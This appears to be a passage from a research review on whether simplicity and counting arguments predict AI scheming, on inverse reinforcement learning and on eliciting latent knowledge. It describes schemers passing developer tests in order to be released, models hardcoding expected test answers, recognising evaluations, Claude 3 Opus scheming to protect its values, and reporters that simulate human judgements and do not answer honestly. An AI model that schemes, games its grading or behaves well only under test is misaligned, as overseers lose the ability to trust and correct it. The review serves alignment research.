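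Hubinger is also unsure how strongly the bias favours schemers. A modest change to training might reverse a 10-bit advantage, but a 10,000-bit advantage might require developers to redesign training completely.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the same form of argument to reach the false conclusion that networks should almost never generalize. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs, so there are more ways to memorize than to generalize.

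Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data, and nearly all of them are useless on new problems. The network still learned to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that do fail in this way by rewarding them for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training doesn't produce them, although they are often close in weight space to the networks it does produce.

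Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument for scheming fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them. Those probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, instead of every face, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network contains a "goal slot" that could hold any goal. In their view, a network learns many rules, which are triggered by different situations, and a goal is a description that people apply to the resulting behaviour. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

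In the discussion that followed, defenders of the counting argument replied that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Such a count already gives simple functions more weight. Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity are then the same argument. There are many programs of the form "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on, but only one that reads "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter program than "the goal is helpfulness", and its goal is set by whatever random bits come next in memory. In the earlier example, if the million 515-bit schemers differ only in a 20-bit slot that names the goal, their total weight is that of a single 495-bit program with the slot left open.

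With weights of this kind, the counting argument no longer predicts overfitting. A function has a 1 in 19,999 chance of matching one of the addition answers by luck, which corresponds to about 14.3 bits. Matching all 992 by luck corresponds to about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs all the lucky functions together by a factor of roughly 2^13,200.

Unlike these lucky functions, a schemer works out the right answers. With another million training examples, the lucky functions would take about 14 million more bits to specify, while the schemer would take no more. The success of neural networks is therefore strong evidence that training avoids memorization but much weaker evidence that it avoids scheming. Belrose and Pope's comparison fails for this reason, although they are right that an unweighted count proves nothing.

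One reviewer of their essay thought that networks learn the intended goal more reliably than the counting argument suggests. Researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fit the data. Byrnes replied that this agent was nowhere near able to scheme, and that once a model can scheme, every long-term goal fits every training example, so moving the coin no longer helps. He accepted that the counting argument is negligible evidence if scheming is not a realistic option for other reasons.

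The objection to goal slots is harder to answer, because both the count of goals and the comparison of their lengths assume that we can change a model's goal and leave everything else alone. Carlsmith doubts this too, and thinks a tangle of habits focused on the current episode would be hard to redirect towards long-term power. But a system can scheme without a goal slot, since some people scheme without one.

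Belrose and Pope also offer direct evidence that the inductive bias of neural networks disfavours scheming. Deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can now escape. The first point applies mainly to a single pass through a network, and many current models write out their reasoning over many passes. The second still applies to these models, but nobody has worked out how many bits it counts against scheming.

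### Estimating the weights from volume

If a function is weighted by the share of weight space that produces it, researchers could try to measure that share. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a way to do this around a single trained network. They start at the trained weights, choose a random direction and find how far they can move before the network's outputs differ from the original by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in the region within these limits.

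Almost all the volume lies along a few long directions. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^14,700 times as much volume. Random directions nearly always miss the long ones, so the simple estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often from directions that affect the output least, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

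For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the parameters as 32-bit numbers would take only about 1 billion bits, so this figure is not the length of the shortest program that behaves like the model.

The result most relevant to scheming comes from an image classifier that they poisoned using the method from Goldstein's group. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume than a normal one, even when they measured volume using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect scheming. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000, so anyone comparing volumes during that period would have picked the normal network as the poisoned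 one.

Such measurements can't yet determine the weights in the counting argument. The method measures the region around one network, while the argument depends on the total over every region that contains schemers, including regions nobody has found. Precision is also a problem, since an error of 0.001% in an estimate of 1.2 billion bits is 12,000 bits, more than the larger of the two gaps that Hubinger considers. Errors may partly cancel when researchers compare two similar networks, but Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Volume also describes random network weights, and they think real training probably doesn't sample networks in proportion to volume and fit. The experiments on the volume hypothesis also found that training adds a bias of its own.

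A more modest use, which seems feasible, is to train a schemer and an honest model to behave alike on ordinary inputs and then compare their volumes. A consistent difference would be the first direct evidence about which one the architecture favours, at least for schemers trained deliberately.

### How much of the ideal prior the arguments need

The claim that many goals could motivate scheming depends on what a capable model would conclude about its situation. Only turning that claim into a probability of scheming requires a prior. Weighting all functions equally would be wrong because networks generalize, and there is no agreed list of goals to weight equally.

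A mild simplicity bias is enough to explain why networks generalize, since the gap between addition and memorization in the example is more than 13,000 bits. But to turn a gap of 50 bits into odds of 10^15 to 1, we have to assume that every bit halves the prior weight and that we know which language to measure the bits in. The Solomonoff prior supplies the first assumption but not the second, since its lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Belrose would be "shocked" if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. That may go too far, given the theorems that link network weights to program length, but none of those theorems is accurate to within 50 bits.

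A schemer depends much less on unlimited computation than the agents in the malign prior argument do. It has to think about its own training rather than simulate a universe, and a model that writes out its reasoning may have plenty of time for that. Carlsmith gives little or no weight to arguments for scheming that start from an unlimited search over programs. Even if those arguments fail, a trained model might still be able to scheme.

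The remaining steps depend on whether training gives models long-term goals, whether the reward matches what developers want, and whether a model can get stuck with an early goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to organize these details of training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

### Selection by behaviour

In their model, training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that earns reward, and a prior determines how likely each pattern is apart from its reward. They compare the combination to Bayesian updating. Suppose, for example, that an AI's intended motive starts with 1,000 times the influence of a motive to seek reward, but reward-seeking gains 1% on the intended motive with every update because it also exploits grading mistakes. Reward-seeking catches up after about 700 updates. If the grading had no mistakes and the two motives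 always led to the same behaviour, reward-seeking would never catch up.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of model that could earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping their influence after training. Schemers want something that influence would later help them get. The third kind has several narrower motives, such as passing the tests in coding tasks and pleasing the grader in conversations, that together lead to high reward. If the reward is flawed, a model with the intended motive would not earn the maximum. For example, a model that refuses to exploit a faulty test will score lower than one that exploits it.

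Schemers, fitness-seekers and patchworks of habits can all behave the same way in training, so which one training produces depends on the prior. Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers because there are so many possible long-term goals. A bias towards faster computation favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers don't have to work out why reward is useful, and it favours a patchwork of habits even more. A schemer that only ever seeks reward in training might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris treat the counting argument as one consideration among several, and they don't put numbers on any of these effects.

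According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, this toy model from March 2026 formalizes why reinforcement learning on varied tasks might favour a general motive, such as reward-seeking, over a narrow one, provided that learning on one task carries over to others. A narrow habit gains strength only on the tasks where it applies.

Developers also select models after training, by testing them and deciding which to release. As a test, they might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, but a schemer that wants to be released would have a reason to refuse, as an honest model would. Such tests could remove the reward-seekers and raise the share of schemers among the models that pass, unless developers have some other way to find the schemers.

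The account leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives and changes them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges this large gap.

### What trained models have done

Current models often do things their developers did not intend in order to score well. Mallen's examples include writing the expected test answers directly into code and training on the test set. We would expect this if training selects for behaviour and the grading is flawed, but it fits a reward-seeker or a patchwork of habits at least as well as a schemer. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a study by Anthropic researchers of a model that cheated in coding tasks but behaved well in conversations, which looks like a patchwork.

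The prior also seems to matter a lot. Mallen and Shlegeris think many models finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. The simplicity argument assumes that a model settles on the best possible strategy, and such a model would have learned to cheat in these ways.

Their clearest example of scheming is Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model. It schemed to protect values related to animal welfare in some situations and long-term harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemed in general. This shows that a trained language model can meet all the requirements for scheming at once, at least in some settings. But its goals did not resemble a random draw from all possible goals, since developers deliberately train for harmlessness and concern for animals is common in human writing. Under a counting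 argument over all possible goals, we would expect a more arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. The example fits better with a prior that gives much of its weight to familiar human values, and it suggests that a model can scheme for goals close to the ones its developers intended.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a prior of this kind. On this account, a language model learns from human text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. If this is right, the likelihood of scheming depends mainly on which characters would scheme and how likely each is given the training data, and much less on the length of a goal in bits. Anthropic is unsure whether later training also gives models goals that belong to no character, and whether the account will still hold as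 that training becomes longer and more intensive.

Models can also learn to recognize tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If developers repeatedly train a model until it passes their evaluations, they may teach it to behave well only in evaluations. A schemer would need to recognize tests, though a model can do so without scheming. This ability makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good motives.

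Motives may also change after training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that models which at first want only to score well could develop shared long-term goals during deployment, for instance by passing information between copies. Mallen considers change during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile behaviour. The counting and simplicity arguments do not cover such changes, because they compare models at the end of training.

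## Whether simplicity can single out human values or honest answers

Simplicity arguments for scheming concern the goals a model ends up with. Some researchers have hoped to use simplicity for alignment by having an AI infer the simplest set of values that explains how people behave, or learn the simplest way of answering questions that agrees with people's answers. In both cases, several explanations fit all the data, and some would be dangerous to act on.

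### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. Most versions assume that people choose the best action for their goals, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an AI has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent these as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

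Suppose Sam wants to quit smoking and manages not to smoke on calm days, but always smokes on stressful ones. At least five pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What an AI maximizing the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Not smoking is good | Picks the best action on calm days and the worst on stressful days | Help Sam quit |
| Indifferent | Every action scores 0 | Follows Sam's policy whatever the reward | Anything |
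| Greedy | 1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest score | Keep Sam's habits as they are |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest score | Reverse Sam's habits |
| Negated | Smoking is good | Picks the worst action on calm days and the best on stressful days | Get Sam to smoke every day |

More observation can't distinguish between these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the pairs still predict the same behavior.

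A preference for short descriptions does little to rule out the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, because all three are close to the shortest possible. Given any pair that explains the policy, a short program can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward. Other short programs can then build each of the three pairs from the policy. If the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and these steps add at most 100, each of the three takes at most 1,000,100. In this example, the negated pair is also at most 100 bits longer than the intended one.

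Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, but this proof doesn't show it. One of their reasons is that the intended pair must specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or wine. Another is that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, so any particular pair includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without finding one.

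### Whether the constant matters

A constant of 100 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10^30 in prior weight, so a pair can be "within a constant" of the simplest and still have almost no weight. One critic suggested that the intended pair might be the shortest way to produce the policy. The degenerate pairs would then consist of the intended pair plus extra code. If that code took 20 bits, the intended pair would have about a million times the weight of each degenerate pair. The critic also thought the argument proved too much. We could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is no help in finding the laws of physics.

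Another commenter replied that physics probably does work by simple laws separate from the starting state, while a brain probably doesn't contain a reward that a planner tries to maximize. The shortest program for someone's behaviour would then not divide into a planner and a reward, so the intended division would take extra information. Armstrong added that a couple of bits would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but near-copies would replace them, and excluding those too would amount to specifying the intended pair by hand. These replies make the conjecture plausible, but they rely on claims about how brains work rather than on the theorem.

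The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If reversing the planner and the reward takes 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours the intended pair by about 1,000 to 1. But on a universal machine whose basic operation is minimization, the negated pair might be shorter. More data couldn't outweigh that choice of machine, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every possible situation.

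Penalizing running time doesn't solve the problem either. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner runs the policy once for each possible action. With eight actions, it takes about eight times as long, which adds only 3 bits under Levin's measure Kt. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner can avoid this extra time if it can read the reward function's code, recognize the policy inside it and run the policy once.

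A learner with limited memory might do better because it has to reuse the same planner for many tasks. Suppose a person's planner takes 10,000 bits and their rewards in 1,000 tasks take 100 bits each, or 110,000 bits in total. With a greedy planner, each reward would also have to encode how the person plans, so storing every reward separately would take about 10 million bits. This rules out the greedy pair, but only if the learner can't store the planning code once and refer to it from every reward. The indifferent planner can still hold a single copy of everything, unless its input also leaves out which task it faces. The negated pair is still almost as short as the intended one.

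On AXRP, Rohin Shah described an attempt to learn the planner and the reward together from simulated human behaviour, using a neural network. Filan asked whether this was "literally impossible", since someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* reports that learning the planner can work better than assuming the wrong one, but that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner that a network could learn.

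People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. An AI trained on human writing could learn many of these, because people constantly describe each other's wishes and mistakes. Given that knowledge, the intended pair might have a short description. But the AI would then be relying on what people say, and it could learn to predict their statements without learning which are true.

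### Translating knowledge or predicting people's answers

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan that puts a fake picture in front of the camera could look as good as one that protects the diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the video, so developers train a reporter, another part of the AI, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

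They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers in training if the human labelers make no mistakes. If a thief later fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

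A penalty on length may not favour the translator, even though the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. The translator may get longer as the predictor becomes more complex, for instance if the predictor represents a room as atoms and the translator has to count the people in it. The simulator's length depends only on how people reason.

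A predictor that understands people may already contain most of what it needs to simulate their answers. In an earlier post, Christiano illustrated this with invented figures for two models that share a trillion-bit world model. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, while predicting human answers takes only 1,000. A prior that weights each model by 2^(−length) would favour the simulator by 2^9000 to 1.

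Christiano proposed closing this gap by learning both ways of answering and requiring them to agree on a set of reliable examples. The learner would specify both, using 11,000 bits, before filling in the part of the world model that covers people. In most possible models of people, the people would use language wrongly and the two ways of answering would disagree, so ruling those models out could save 10,000 bits. The total would then be a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone, so at best the translator and the simulator would be tied.

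### Whether speed favours honesty

A penalty on running time was meant to favour the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out about the vault, while the simulator has to go through a person's reasoning for every question. But if the training questions are easy, the time needed to simulate a person stays fixed as the predictor grows. If that simulation takes a billion steps, a translator that takes a million is faster, but one that has to check 10^13 parts of a huge predictor is slower. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach more promising than a penalty on length, because a training set with hard enough questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

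They also considered penalizing reporters that wait for later stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator seems to need the finished video, while the translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the theft takes place. Their counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will answer sooner than an honest one and miss the theft.

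The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* cover 197 further proposals, including one to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. If a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, it eventually goes up between two frames. The simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a tiny change to the text but a large change to the world it describes, so the translator's answers would be the ones that change abruptly.

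Several counterexamples in the prize results assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. The researchers wanted a method that would work however training shapes the predictor, so a counterexample only had to be possible. These cases show that favoring simple or fast reporters doesn't guarantee one that translates, but they don't show which reporter a real network would learn.

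### Replacing the network's prior with people's judgement

In 2020 Christiano argued that the simplicity bias of neural networks is the wrong prior, because it can make them generalize in ways that people wouldn't endorse. This could favour dangerous AI systems if it affects some systems more than others. An AI that wants to maximize its total reward may need only predictions that training can check, while an AI that promotes human welfare has to know whether people are actually well, not just what they will say. If networks generalize well only on checkable questions, AIs with simple goals like maximizing reward will have an advantage.

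Christiano also worried that, as in the malign prior argument, the best predictor under such a prior might be an agent that predicts well only while someone can check its predictions. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces both worries to the network's preference for a certain kind of simple fit.

Christiano's proposed remedy is called learning the prior, or imitative generalization. Instead of fitting a network directly to past data, the developers search for a set of notes Z, written for people to read, that maximizes

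log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(answer | question, Z) over the past data.

A person judges how plausible the notes are, which gives Prior(Z), and predicts each answer assuming the notes are true. In the maze with red doors, the notes "the goal is the door" and "the goal is anything red" would fit the training data equally well, but a person could give the note about doors a higher prior. A network then learns to imitate the person's predictions on a random sample of the questions it will face in use, so it doesn't have to generalize to a new kind of question.

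Useful notes might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need other AI systems to help judge them. Christiano and colleagues later added that the notes that predict best might contain no familiar concepts, such as "diamond", so people could not use them to answer questions about diamonds.

Training on a random sample also controls only the average error. Suppose each of a network's answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a disastrous error. If the network trains on 1,000 answers and then gives 10,000 in use, such an error has about a 10% chance of appearing in training and a 63% chance of appearing in use. When a commenter raised a case like this, Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate solution.

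### What real networks might learn

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback alone can't guarantee honesty. Their proof doesn't use program length or running time. If the evaluators' mistakes in training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward copies those mistakes. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models may produce one that predicts the evaluators' judgements.

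Neither this ambiguity nor the one between Sam's five pairs depends on constants, and both apply to real networks. The claims that the intended values or honest answers take longer to describe depend on lengths that nobody has measured and that earlier training could change. The hope that speed favours honesty depends on how a particular network stores information.

Friedl and colleagues' result about mistakes also assumes that training finds a model with the highest possible reward. A network with a simplicity bias might not learn to copy rare mistakes. For example, if describing how people go wrong takes 5,000 bits and saves 0.01 bits per answer, copying the mistakes shortens the total description only after 500,000 answers.

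To study learning from flawed feedback, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for human supervisors (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025). According to *Trust Functions* (2026), the strong model can become more accurate than its teacher, which it couldn't do by copying the teacher exactly. It still does worse than a model trained on correct labels, and confident errors in the labels can cause much more damage when the data change. These networks seem to learn something between the correct labels and the teacher's labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It proposes training a model under several levels of oversight quality so that, when used, the model can draw on what it knows about an ideal evaluator.

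*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether models learn to be honest more easily when the training labels match their beliefs. The researchers chose difficult questions that a model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, and trained it to say whether its answers were true. Training on factually correct labels, which contradicted the model's beliefs, mostly failed to make it more honest in other situations. Much of the improvement returned when the labels matched its beliefs instead, even though those labels were factually wrong. This suggests that "report what you believe" can be an easy rule for a network to learn. However, developers can use such labels only where they already know what the model believes.

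Modeling the world more accurately doesn't seem to make a model more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model what it believes, then checks whether the model contradicts those beliefs under pressure. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but were not reliably more honest about them.
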